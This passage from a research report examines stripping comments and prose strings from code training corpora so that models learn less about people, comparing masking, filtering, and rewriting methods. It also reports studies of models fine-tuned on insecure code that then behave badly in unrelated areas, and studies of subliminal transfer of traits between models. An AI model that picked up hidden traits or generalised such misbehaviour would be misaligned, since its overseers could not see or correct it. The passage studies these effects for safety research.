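A more selective program could mask only the text that goes to logging, printing and exception calls. In the `send_reminder` function, this would mask the error message and the log entry, which contain 67 of the 160 non-space characters in the function's strings. It would leave the whole email, as well as interface text, most help text, test data and prompts for language models.

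This method breaks less code, but it can still cause failures. Tests sometimes check the exact wording of an error message, and printed text can be a program's result, as when a contest problem requires the answer "YES" or "NO". Log messages contain fields such as `%s`, which the masking program has to keep so the code can still insert values. The masking program also has to trace variables, because programmers often store a message in a variable and log it later.

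A classifier could instead examine the text itself. The simplest classifier would use the verb test that Basmov and colleagues applied to prompts. A trained classifier could also consider spaces, punctuation, slashes and the human language of the text. Either classifier would remove sentences wherever they occurred, including in emails and prompts, and keep most paths, patterns and queries. The verb test would also keep short labels such as "widow".

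However, some sentences affect how a program runs. Many programs translate their interface by looking up the English sentence in a translation file. If a classifier masks "Please pay by Friday" in the code but not in that file, German customers will no longer see the German version.

There doesn't seem to be a published test of either method on a training corpus.

### A selective procedure

The methods can be combined:

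1. Parse each file and list its strings. Treat neighboring pieces as one string if the language joins them automatically.
2. Find the call or other code that uses each string, following variables where necessary. Keep dictionary keys, file paths, search patterns and database queries.
3. Test the remaining strings for prose, in every human language the project uses.
4. Replace each piece of prose with a numbered placeholder, using one table for the whole project, including its tests and translation files. Keep format fields and line breaks.
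5. Run the project's tests before and after masking. If a test fails only afterward, restore the strings involved.

With the verb test in step 3, the stripped reminder function would become:

```python
def send_reminder(customer, invoice):
    if not customer.email:
        raise ValueError("TEXT_1")
    subject = "Overdue: invoice #" + invoice.number
    body = ("Dear " + customer.name + "TEXT_2")
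    send_email(customer.email, subject, body)
    log.info("TEXT_3")
```

This masks 140 of the 160 characters. The subject line and "Dear" stay because they contain no verb, assuming the parser recognizes "invoice" as a noun. The identifiers still show that the program reminds customers about invoices.

Step 5 would be the hardest to carry out on a large corpus. Many projects have no tests, or have tests that need a particular database or operating system. A developer could test a sample of projects and use the results to improve the earlier steps. Passing tests would be only moderate evidence that the masking was safe, since tests seldom check every string.

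### Measured effects on models

In the available comparisons, models usually score better on masked code. Clement and colleagues tested a 125-million-parameter model on 833 Python functions and counted how often it predicted the next five tokens exactly. *An Empirical Study on the Usage of BERT Models for Code Completion* (2021) measured how many of a model's predicted tokens a programmer would have to change. *Modeling Vocabulary for Big Code Machine Learning* reports the mean reciprocal rank of the correct next token, given here on a scale from 0 to 1.

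| Comparison | Strings unmasked | Strings masked |
|---|---|---|
| Clement and colleagues, exact match | 49.4% | 62.4% |
| BERT study, tokens to change in Java (lower is better) | 35% | 25% |
| BERT study, tokens to change in Android code (lower is better) | 24% | 20% |
| *Modeling Vocabulary*, 5,000-piece vocabulary | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| *Modeling Vocabulary*, 10,000-piece vocabulary | 0.78 | 0.78 |

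These scores don't show that masking makes a model better at programming, because masking also made the tests easier. If the next string in a program is "Overdue: invoice #", a model for unmasked code has to produce those exact words, while a model for masked code only has to produce a placeholder. The scores could also reflect other differences, since the BERT study masked identifiers too and the models in *Modeling Vocabulary* trained for different lengths of time.

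Masking can also hide information that a model needs. *Syntax Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that a small repair model produced valid code 94% of the time but never the correct repair. The paper partly attributes this to replacing names with placeholders, since a model can't detect that a programmer wrote `studentCount` for `courseCount` if both names have been replaced by numbered placeholders. Placeholders can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tufano and colleagues' model also worked on masked code and produced the programmer's own repair in 9% to 50% of cases, depending on how many attempts it had. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that hiding names and prose made models much worse at describing a program's purpose but mostly didn't affect their predictions of what it would do.

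Ispas and Nisioi used masking for a different purpose in their 2026 detector of AI-written code. They replaced the strings and numbers in a random 15% of training examples to keep the detector from relying on surface details that might not carry over to other programming languages. Python made up 91.5% of the original training data, while the test included languages missing from it, such as JavaScript and Go. This kind of masking doesn't keep string text out of a model, because the other 85% of examples still contain it. They didn't measure the effect of masking separately from their other techniques, and their model only classifies code, so the results can't show what a code generator would lose.

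No published study seems to have measured that loss. Researchers could measure it by training one generator on ordinary strings and another on masked ones, then running the programs each wrote for the same tasks. The tasks should include some that need only strings a user can supply, such as the wording of an email, and some that need strings the model must have learned in training, such as the date format `"%Y-%m-%d"`. A generator trained with every string masked might do well on the first kind and badly on the second. Masking only prose should do much less harm, since the model would still learn the technical strings.

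## Whether a stripped corpus still teaches a model about people

A model trained only on stripped code would know much less about people than an ordinary language model, but it would probably still know something. Even a small share of leftover prose in a corpus of billions of tokens adds up to millions of words, and code can imply facts about people without stating them. How much a model would learn from this is unknown, because nobody seems to have trained one from scratch on stripped code and tested its social knowledge.

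### Three aims

Someone who strips a corpus for safety reasons may have any of three aims, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

| Aim | How to check it | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| No readable text about people in the corpus | Search the corpus | Counts of strings, missed comments and other prose |
| Less knowledge about people in the model | Test the model | Experiments with very small corpora and with filtered ones |
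| No usable human model | See what the model can do after more training, or with more information in its prompt | Experiments on later training, scattered hints and AI-written data |

Stripping alone leaves readable text about people in the corpus. It almost certainly reduces a model's knowledge of people, though by an unknown amount.

The safety proposals depend mostly on the absence of a human model, which is the hardest of the three to achieve. A model could know very few facts about people and still have a usable human model, for example if it learned from ratings what its reviewers approve of.

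### How many words are left

Stripping removed 4.1 billion tokens from Song and colleagues' Python files and left 16.7 billion. The table shows how much prose would remain under various assumptions, counting each token as three-quarters of an English word, which is typical for prose.

| Leftover text | Tokens | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Prose in strings, if it is 0.1% of the stripped files | 17 million | 13 million |
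| Prose in strings, if it is 1% | 167 million | 125 million |
| Prose in strings, if it is 5% | 835 million | 630 million |
| Comments, if the stripper misses 0.5% of the text it should remove | 20 million | 15 million |
| Comments, if 9.7% of files go through unstripped | 400 million | 300 million |

The last row applies only if the pipeline leaves comments in the Python files that Fujii and colleagues couldn't compile. It doesn't apply to Song and colleagues' files, because their method doesn't need valid code.

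Of the three figures for strings, 1% seems the most realistic. In the older corpus described earlier, strings made up 8.5% of the tokens left after masking comments. Prose would be 1% of those tokens if it made up about an eighth of the string text, but reaching 5% would take more than half. Python is only about a seventh of the code in StarCoder's ten main languages. If the other nine have similar shares of prose in their strings, 1% of all ten would be more than a billion tokens.

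Most of this prose is about machines, and much of it is repetitive. A corpus may contain "File not found" a hundred thousand times, and a model learns almost nothing from the last 99,000 copies. The amount of varied text about people must be far smaller than the table's figures, perhaps a tenth or less.

### What models learn from that many words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as much language as a child hears, gives some idea of what a model can learn from so little text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes one track limited to 10 million words and another limited to 100 million. Those limits are close to the 0.1% and 1% estimates for strings.

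Models can learn a lot of English from this much text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning entries in the first competition outperformed models trained on trillions of words. But knowledge of the world seems to take much more text than grammar does. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. Between 10 million and 100 million words were enough for most of the features of grammar and meaning tested, while common sense required far more.

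*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) found the same pattern in small models trained on even less text, transcripts of what 20 families said around their young children. The scores below are for a model with 124 million parameters, and guessing would give 50% on each test.

| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Properties of categories | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average) | 142,094 | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
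| The family with the most text | 725,600 | 58.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2,841,873 | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

The world-knowledge test is EWoK, from *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024). It measures whether a model can match a statement with a plausible context in eleven areas, including social interactions such as helping and hindering. After training on 2.8 million tokens of family conversation, the model still scored at chance level.

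Feng and colleagues also trained models on 10 to 200 million tokens of invented conversations between children and adults, written by GPT-4. Scores on all four tests, including one of world knowledge, rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens. A small model therefore begins to learn about the world at roughly 17 to 167 million tokens, provided the text is rich enough.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of the latest BabyLM corpus, about 85% of which is conversation, film subtitles or children's stories. People in such text often want things, misunderstand one another and make up. A hundred million words of string text, such as labels and error messages, would probably teach a model much less about people, though prompts and email templates might come closer.

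However, the code itself gives a model trained on stripped code one advantage over the BabyLM models. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that 100 million words were too few for a model to learn reliably from examples in its prompt. They cite work by Olsson and colleagues in which the internal mechanism for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The stripped Python corpus has several times that many, so a model trained on it could probably pick up patterns from a prompt, including how a particular customer writes or what a particular reviewer accepts.

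### Removing a subject from web text

The best evidence that removing text can keep knowledge out of a model comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons.

O'Brien and colleagues used a filter with two stages. They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged training documents that contained enough of those terms. A small classifier, trained on labeled examples, could then judge the flagged documents by their content. For the main part of training, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, one version of the filter used the classifier, which reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

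The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects, but they did no better than chance on a test of the removed subject that scored each possible answer separately.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The models were substantially resistant to this training, and remained so more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material in pretraining and then had it suppressed by existing methods.

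The filtered models lacked the facts but could still use them when the prompt supplied them. They did well on 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers when they received the abstract along with the question. A second safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and helpful abstracts together.

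These results are encouraging if the goal is a model that knows less about people, but less so if the goal is a model with no usable knowledge of them, because a coding assistant constantly receives complaints, requests and reviews in its prompt and could draw on those. However, the biology models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary English, which helped them understand an abstract. A model trained only on stripped code might not understand a complaint well enough to use it.

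### Why people are harder to filter out than biology

A list of technical terms can flag virology documents because most other documents never mention those terms. No similar list works for people, since one that included "customer", "name" and "user" would flag most business software, and one without them would miss much of the information about customers in programs.

Knowledge of people is also spread much more widely. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, that require no precise knowledge. They tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful content filtered out, and those models weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data.

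Some knowledge about people is precise and appears in few documents, such as the rules for a widow's pension. But a model can learn that people dislike nagging from almost any kind of text, so removing a tenth or even nine-tenths of the sources might make little difference.

Unwanted human material can easily go unnoticed in a training corpus, as it did in BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words chosen to resemble what children hear and read. Gul and colleagues report that it contained a higher share of toxic and hateful sentences, including racist and sexualized text, than the data for larger models such as BERT. The organizers did not release a cleaned version until the fourth competition.

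Ignorance about people would also be much easier to undo. O'Brien and colleagues argue that their filter would be a real obstacle to an attacker because good training text on dangerous biology is hard to get. The dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Text about people is free and easy to find. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia articles, the models learned nothing more about the removed biology. But the same articles contain a lot of information about people, so even this harmless fine-tuning would begin to teach a model about them.

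### Inferring what the corpus doesn't state

Suppose a developer removed every sentence from a billing program, including those in strings. These lines would still be there:

```python
MAX_PASSWORD_TRIES = 5
SECOND_REMINDER_AFTER_DAYS = 14
RETIREMENT_AGE = 67
ask_twice_before(delete_account)
```

Code stripped of comments and docstrings still contains hints that people mistype passwords, forget bills, retire in their sixties and regret hasty decisions. Each hint is weak, but a large corpus contains millions of them.

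*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether language models can combine such hints. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned to predict distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". No training example identified a labeled place, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers from the place being described. Asked which city a label stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time. It could also often tell a typical food of that city's country from those of neighboring countries.

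In another task, the training data was Python code showing inputs and outputs of functions with meaningless names. The model could write definitions for most of the simple functions, though it had never seen one defined during this training. In a third, it learned the bias of a coin from examples that each showed a single flip. Distinguishing a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model must have combined information from many examples.

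Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought the models of the time were unlikely to use it in situations that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they gave both, and today's best models are far more capable than either.

A bigger reservation is that GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, so it only had to identify which known city fitted the distances. A model trained on stripped code would have to form the concept of a forgetful customer from the hints themselves, which is much harder. The functions are a closer parallel to code, but there too the model had already learned what addition and division were.

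Later experiments found that models make the same kind of inference about their own behavior. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose risky options and called themselves risky when asked. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats this as the same ability as identifying a hidden city, since in both cases the model finds a pattern common to many training examples.

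Training on code can also change how a model treats people, at least if the model has already learned about people. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models fine-tuned on insecure code could report that they wrote insecure code, and such training also made models behave badly in unrelated areas. Fine-tuning an ordinary model on stripped code may therefore change more than its programming.

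### AI-written code and subliminal learning

If subliminal learning works with code, deleting every comment from an AI-written program could still leave traces of the author model's traits in the code. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, in which a "teacher" model with a preference for some animal produced data such as number sequences. Cloud and colleagues filtered out any reference to the animal and trained a "student" model on the rest, and the student acquired the preference.

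The effect depends heavily on whether teacher and student started as the same model. Cloud and colleagues say this is because training on a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. For example, a Qwen model trained on numbers from an OLMo model that favored cats named cats as its favorite 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training.

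Tang and colleagues ran many more experiments, mostly on very small models, and found that transfer can occur without a shared starting point but is usually much weaker. They counted transfer only when a student's preference was stronger than that of every comparison student trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Students that passed this test | Median increase among them |
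|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The preference could sometimes pass through very crude statistics. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that occurred equally often, Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect. The type of data matters too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that a preference can transfer between different models when the teacher's answers cover many subjects.

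A model trained from scratch on stripped code starts from new random weights, so code from Claude or GPT models in its corpus should transmit their traits weakly, if at all. The risk is greater when a developer trains one version of a model on synthetic code written by another version of the same model. Removing comments from that code would offer little protection. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which transfer mostly disappeared when researchers masked the rare tokens where teacher models with different traits would have differed, and an ordinary comment stripper cannot identify those tokens.

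It is also uncertain whether an understanding of people could pass between models in this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions the transfer of some capabilities, such as predicting a random network's output. It also notes that in studies of preferences, a student model may have acquired only the concept of an owl and not a liking for owls. Understanding how people think is far more complicated than either, and none of these experiments tested whether it transfers.

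### Whether a large reduction is enough

A developer who only wants a tool to complete lines or translate Java into Python may not need to remove everything. Ordinary models are trained on trillions of words, many of them about people. Under the 1% estimate, about 125 million words would remain, thousands of times fewer, and most of those describe files, networks and invalid dates. The BabyLM results suggest that even conversation and stories on that scale teach a small model little beyond the language itself. *Deep Ignorance* reports that even an imperfect filter can leave a lasting gap, which training on 300 million tokens of concentrated text didn't easily fill.

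Such a tool would also have few chances to use what it had learned about people. It produces a line or a function at a time, which programmers can check by running the code, and it doesn't need to hold a conversation or learn from ratings. Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about far more advanced systems, so there is a strong case for accepting a large reduction in what a small completion tool learns about people.

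The case that stripping keeps a model from learning about people is much weaker for a capable coding agent. An agent reads users' complaints, and developers usually train it further on human feedback, so it can keep learning about people after pretraining. A more capable model can also learn more from the same text, so a corpus that teaches a small model little about people might teach a large one more. Even a large reduction in what a model learns about people doesn't give inspectors the simple test that Garrabrant hoped for.

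### The missing experiment

A direct test would train identical models from scratch on stripped and unstripped code and compare what they know about people. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) notes that its code data contained English in comments and strings but leaves the removal of comments to later work.

Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024) came closest to answering this question in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage*, but they tested logic, not social knowledge. They trained models with 124 million parameters on three passes over about 200 million tokens of Python. They removed comments and docstrings from one version of the data, and in two others they also shuffled the identifiers or replaced them with random strings. Each test prompt included three solved examples.

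| Training data | Formal logic | Simple reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Python | 34% | 5% |
| Without comments and docstrings | 23% | 4% |
| Also with shuffled identifiers | 0% | 0% |
| Also with random identifiers | 0% | 1% |

The logic problems have three possible answers, so 34% is about what guessing would give. The scores mainly measure whether a model could follow the examples and reply with one of the permitted answers. The model trained without comments often could, so it seems to have learned from the remaining code to handle an English prompt to some extent. The English in the identifiers does not seem to be enough to explain this ability. Random identifiers destroyed it, but so did shuffling, which left the English words in place.

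A social version of this experiment would need larger models, because if the model trained on unstripped code is too small to pass a test of reasoning about beliefs, the comparison will show nothing about stripping. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open models short stories in which one character puts an object in a box and another moves it to a basket. The first character sees the move in some stories but not in others. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "box" and "basket" as the place where the first character would look. Only 14 of the models responded reliably to what the character knew. The best were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and the average was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose by about eight points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

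As with programming tests, some questions should be in code, so that a model doesn't fail only because it can't read English well. For instance, a researcher could check whether the model assigns a higher probability to `send_condolences` than to `send_birthday_offer` after the line `close_account("Ben Okafor", reason="died")`. The tests would also need protection against shortcuts such as choosing the longest answer, which O'Brien and colleagues found scored 46% on their four-option biology test.

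Two more groups of models would make the results easier to interpret. One would train on stripped code with the prose in strings also masked, to show how much that prose contributes. The other would train on stripped code plus 10 or 100 million words of conversation and stories, so that researchers could express what the stripped code taught as an equivalent amount of ordinary text.

Finally, the researchers should fine-tune all the models on the same text about people in small steps, testing them after each one. If the stripped model caught up after a few thousand examples, stripping would have delayed its learning about people but done little to prevent it. If it stayed behind after hundreds of millions of tokens, as the biology models did, even imperfect stripping could be a useful safeguard.

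## Cleaning or rewriting comments instead of deleting them

Instead of keeping or deleting every comment, a developer can clean the comments, keep only certain kinds, have a language model rewrite them, or replace them with types and tests. Cleaning and rewriting have both raised models' scores, but researchers used them to improve the English in the data rather than reduce the amount of it, and rewriting usually adds prose. Keeping only technical comments or replacing prose with tests suits the safety aim better, but nobody seems to have trained a model on a corpus treated in either of those ways.

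### Cleaning comments for summarization

Many of the commented functions used to train code summarization models are faulty. In *Are We Building on the Rock?*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) had nine people examine 1,600 pairs of functions and comments from four widely used datasets. They sorted the faults into twelve types and wrote a rule-based program to detect each type.

| Dataset | Pairs | Faulty pairs | Most common fault |
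|---|---|---|---|
| Funcom (Java) | 2,149,121 | 65.8% | Automatically generated code |
| TLC (Java) | 87,136 | 41.9% | Extra text after the first sentence |
| CodeSearchNet (Java part) | 496,688 | 37.2% | Stray HTML tags and web addresses |
| PCSD (Python) | 105,540 | 31.2% | Sentences cut off in the middle |

They then trained three summarization models on each dataset before and after cleaning. Cleaning discards some pairs, so they also trained on a random sample of the original pairs as large as the cleaned set. These are the BLEU scores for NCS, the one model of the three that writes its summaries without looking up similar code:

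| Dataset | Original | Random sample | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funcom | 6.42 | 5.31 | 7.64 |
| TLC | 27.09 | 23.89 | 31.38 |
| CodeSearchNet | 3.02 | 2.88 | 3.87 |
| PCSD | 11.36 | 10.17 | 16.48 |

Cleaning raised the three models' scores by an average of 40%, 27% and 35% across the four datasets. Shi and colleagues report 27%, 21% and 24% because they divided each increase by the score after cleaning instead of the score before.

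Part of the gain may arise only because cleaned training comments match the test comments more closely. The test compared every model's output with cleaned comments, so a model that had learned to write stray HTML tags lost points even when its description was right. NNGen, which copies the comment of the most similar function, scored 20.7 on TLC with all the original pairs but 27.5 with a random sample of them. That difference is hard to explain, and it suggests that NNGen's score of 35.2 after cleaning may be partly due to chance.

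Cleaning removes very little language about people. The rules delete questions, such as "Do we need to show the upgrade wizard prompt?", and notes about unfinished work, both of which programmers often use to address one another. But questions occur in fewer than 1% of the pairs in each dataset, and notes about unfinished work in 1% to 4%. The rules also restore some English by completing sentences that earlier processing had cut off.

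### Filtering for good English

In *Preprocessing Source Code Comments for Linguistic Models*, Matskevich and Gordon (2022) collected 2,436,575 comments and docstrings from 840 popular Python projects. They wanted comments that would teach a model to write English, so they filtered out duplicates, copyright notices, text in other languages, and comments that contained code, formulas or markup.

The paper reports removing 74% of the raw comments, but 1,277,176 were left, so the true figure is about 48%. The mistake seems to come from an earlier step, which the paper describes as a 66.5% reduction even though about 68% of the comments remained.

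The filters were tested by training two small models to finish a comment from its first few words. With the full filters instead of basic cleaning, completions containing leftover code fell from 804 to 94 per 10,000 for a model based on word counts, and from 179 to 36 per 10,000 for a neural network. Neither model wrote programs, so the experiment can't show whether filtered comments help with programming.

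These filters do the opposite of what the safety aim requires. They would delete a docstring that consists of a formula and two sample calls, and keep "Ana in billing wants weekends counted too." A safety researcher could reverse them to keep the formulas and sample calls and delete the prose. The filters are mostly simple text patterns, so a person can read them to see what they will remove. However, Matskevich and Gordon found that code and formulas often appear inside ordinary sentences and are hard to separate out. A reversed filter would also keep commented-out code, which can lead AI assistants to write code with more defects.

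### Selecting comments by purpose

Several studies sort comments into the same five purposes as the bug-fixing experiment, with a sixth group for vague remarks such as "The implementation is awesome." If the aim is to drop talk about people, the choice for `days_overdue` might look like this:

| Purpose | What the comment describes | Invented example | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | The function's job | "Return how many days late the customer is." | Keep, but change "the customer" to "the invoice" |
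| How | The steps it takes | "Subtract the due date from today's date." | Keep |
| Usage | When or how to call it | "Load the invoice before calling this." | Keep |
| Property | What must be true before or after it runs | "The result is never negative." | Keep |
| Why | The reason for it | "Ana in billing wants weekends counted too." | Delete, or shorten to "Weekends count." |

The shortened version has become a property comment. It keeps the fact that a programmer needs and drops the person who asked for it.

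A comment's purpose is only a rough guide to whether it mentions people, though. "Uses whole days because due dates have no time of day" is a why comment that doesn't mention people, and "Don't run this while the billing team is at lunch" is a usage comment that does. A careful selection would need to check for mentions of people separately.

Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Developer-Intent Driven Code Comment Generation*, had developers label 20,000 Java comments by purpose. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Why My Code Summarization Model Does Not Work*, did the same with another 20,000 and got very different proportions:

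| Purpose | Mu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What | 61.3% | 20.5% |
| How | 14.7% | 14.1% |
| Usage | 2.9% | 51.0% |
| Property | 11.4% | 1.5% |
| Why | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Vague | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how each team separated "what" comments from "usage" comments. Chen and colleagues counted "checks if the variable is built-in" as a usage comment, though it could equally describe what the function does. The difference matters less here because both kinds of comment would stay. By either count, deleting the "why" and vague comments would remove only 10% to 13% of the total.

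Mu and colleagues also trained a classifier to label comments, and it found 86% of the why comments. If the 4.1 billion tokens that Song and colleagues stripped from StarCoder's Python files had the same mix of purposes, the classifier would keep about 50 million tokens of why comments. The real number could be higher, because both teams labeled single sentences that describe a whole method, and remarks inside a function, like the one about Ana, may give reasons more often. Longer comments mix purposes (2.8 on average in a sample of 100), so the classifier would have to judge each sentence separately.

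Nobody seems to have measured how this selection would affect a model's accuracy. It would keep comments on how code works, which gave most of the benefit in the bug-fixing experiment. It would also keep "what" comments, though these may be worth less. *MESIA* (2024) found that most comments that add little to the code were "what" comments. "Why" comments are harder to replace. Chen and colleagues note that they often depend on business knowledge that isn't in the method, so a model can't work them out from the code.

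### Rewriting the corpus with a language model

The largest gains come from having a language model rewrite the training code along with its comments. Fujii and colleagues first removed Python files that didn't compile or scored badly with a linter. They lowered a file's score in proportion to its comments, because some files were nearly all text. The penalty is mild because each comment counts as one token, like a bracket, however long it is, and docstrings don't count.

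Meta's Llama 3.3 70B then rewrote the remaining files twice. The first rewrite added docstrings, comments, type declarations and error handling, and gave variables and functions clearer names. The second made each file work on its own, replaced slow algorithms, and turned trivial programs into more instructive ones.

To compare the versions, they further trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 50 billion tokens, 8 billion of which were the code being tested.

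| Code in the training data | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Original files | 36.9% |
| Files that compile | 37.9% |
| Files that compile and satisfy the linter | 39.5% |
| The same, with comments only in English or Japanese | 38.4% |
| First rewrite | 48.6% |
| Second rewrite | 54.0% |
| Second rewrite, with comments translated into Japanese in a tenth of the data | 53.3% |

Rewriting added 14.5 points, far more than filtering did. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from comments, because each rewrite changed many things at once and no run rewrote the code without comments. The two runs that changed only the language of comments changed the score by about one point, or one or two problems out of 164. Song and colleagues added comments without changing the code, so their experiments are better evidence of how much comments matter.

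NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also reports that code generation improved after a model rephrased the training code. Newer corpora surround rewritten code with even more English. *UltraData-Code* (2026) reports an average pass@1 of 46.4% when each training example combined a textbook-style task with rewritten code, and 45.1% when the two were in separate examples. In *CodeAlchemy* (2026), IBM researchers Gupta, Prasad and Panda generated more than 500 billion tokens from code in 15 languages, using five methods, one of which turns code into conversations.

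### Why rewriting is a problem for the safety aim

The rewriting model was trained on human text, so it can add knowledge about people to a corpus that didn't contain it. In Fujii and colleagues' prompt for the first rewrite, one criterion is whether comments "provide context and rationale", which calls for comments that explain why the code does something. But the model has only the file to work from and no information about Ana. If it has to explain why a program sends a second reminder after 14 days, it may write that customers often forget the first. This would replace one programmer's remark about a colleague with a general statement about people, which is probably more useful for building a human model.

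The trained model can also pick up the rewriting model's style. After the first rewrite, MBPP scores fell by about 10 points because the trained model used standard Python style for function names even when a test called the function by a nonstandard name. Fujii and colleagues dropped MBPP for this reason and warn that their data may reflect the rewriting model's preferences.

Some researchers want this kind of transfer. Paulsen, Papadakis and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Semantic Supervision for Contrastive Code Representation Learning in Small Transformers*, trained a small code-search model on descriptions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which worked better than programmers' docstrings. They describe the method as a way to transfer a large model's understanding of code to a small one. The descriptions are about code, but nothing in the method would prevent other knowledge from being transferred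 too. Subliminal learning is a further risk if the two models share a starting point.

A developer could also use a language model to remove references to people from comments. The model could change "Return how many days late the customer is" to "Return the number of days since the due date", and it would catch many references that a word list would miss. The safest version would let the model mark sentences for deletion but not write any. The model would still affect which sentences stay in the corpus, but the original programmers would have written all the remaining text.

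Rewriting also takes more compute than stripping. Fujii and colleagues estimate that rewriting about 21 million files took 23,700 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, 15 times as many as one of their training runs. Stripping the same files needs only ordinary processors, and a small classifier that marks sentences would use far less compute than a 70-billion-parameter model that rewrites them.

### Types, contracts and tests

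Types and tests can state some of what comments explain. So can contracts, which are conditions that must hold before or after a function runs. Without its log message, `days_overdue` could become:

```python
def days_overdue(invoice: Invoice, today: date) -> int:
    late = max((today - invoice.due).days, 0)
    assert late >= 0
    return late

friday, monday = date(2026, 3, 6), date(2026, 3, 9)
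assert days_overdue(Invoice(due=friday), monday) == 3
assert days_overdue(Invoice(due=monday), friday) == 0
```

The `assert` inside the function replaces the property comment with a contract. The first test shows that weekends count, since an invoice due on Friday is three days late on Monday. The only thing missing is the reason for counting them. A programmer who wondered whether this was a mistake would learn from the test that it was deliberate, but not whom to ask about changing it.

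Before a developer deletes comments, programs can convert some of them into specifications and tests. Matskevich and Gordon describe tools by Blasi, Goffi and their colleagues that do this for Java documentation. The tools depend on standard tags such as `@param`, which introduces the description of an input, and they miss the same information when it appears in an ordinary sentence.

There is little evidence that formal statements make up for missing comments in training. Fujii and colleagues added types and docstrings in the same rewrite, so their scores don't isolate the effect of either. Van Dam and colleagues found that models completed TypeScript code better without type annotations, but they didn't test types as a substitute for comments. No published experiment seems to have tried contracts or tests as a substitute.

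The closest comparison used execution traces, which are records of what a program does as it runs. Paulsen and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on about 18,000 C programs with GPT-4o's descriptions and another on the same programs with traces.

| Task | Score | English descriptions | Execution traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding programs that solve the same problem | MAP | 85.5 | 85.8 |
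| Detecting security flaws | F1 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| Matching a program to its problem's title | Ranking accuracy | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| Matching a program to its topic labels | Ranking accuracy | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| Choosing a topic label from ten | F1 | 22.0 | 28.1 |

The copy trained on traces did about as well as the copy trained on English descriptions on four tasks and better on the fifth. This is encouraging for training without prose, but both copies started from UniXcoder, which had already learned from programmers' comments. Traces are also harder to collect than descriptions because someone has to run every program.

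Formal statements can also mention people, as the test about Ruth and Ben Okafor showed. A developer who replaces comments with tests would have to use neutral names and values in the tests, such as invoices and dates.
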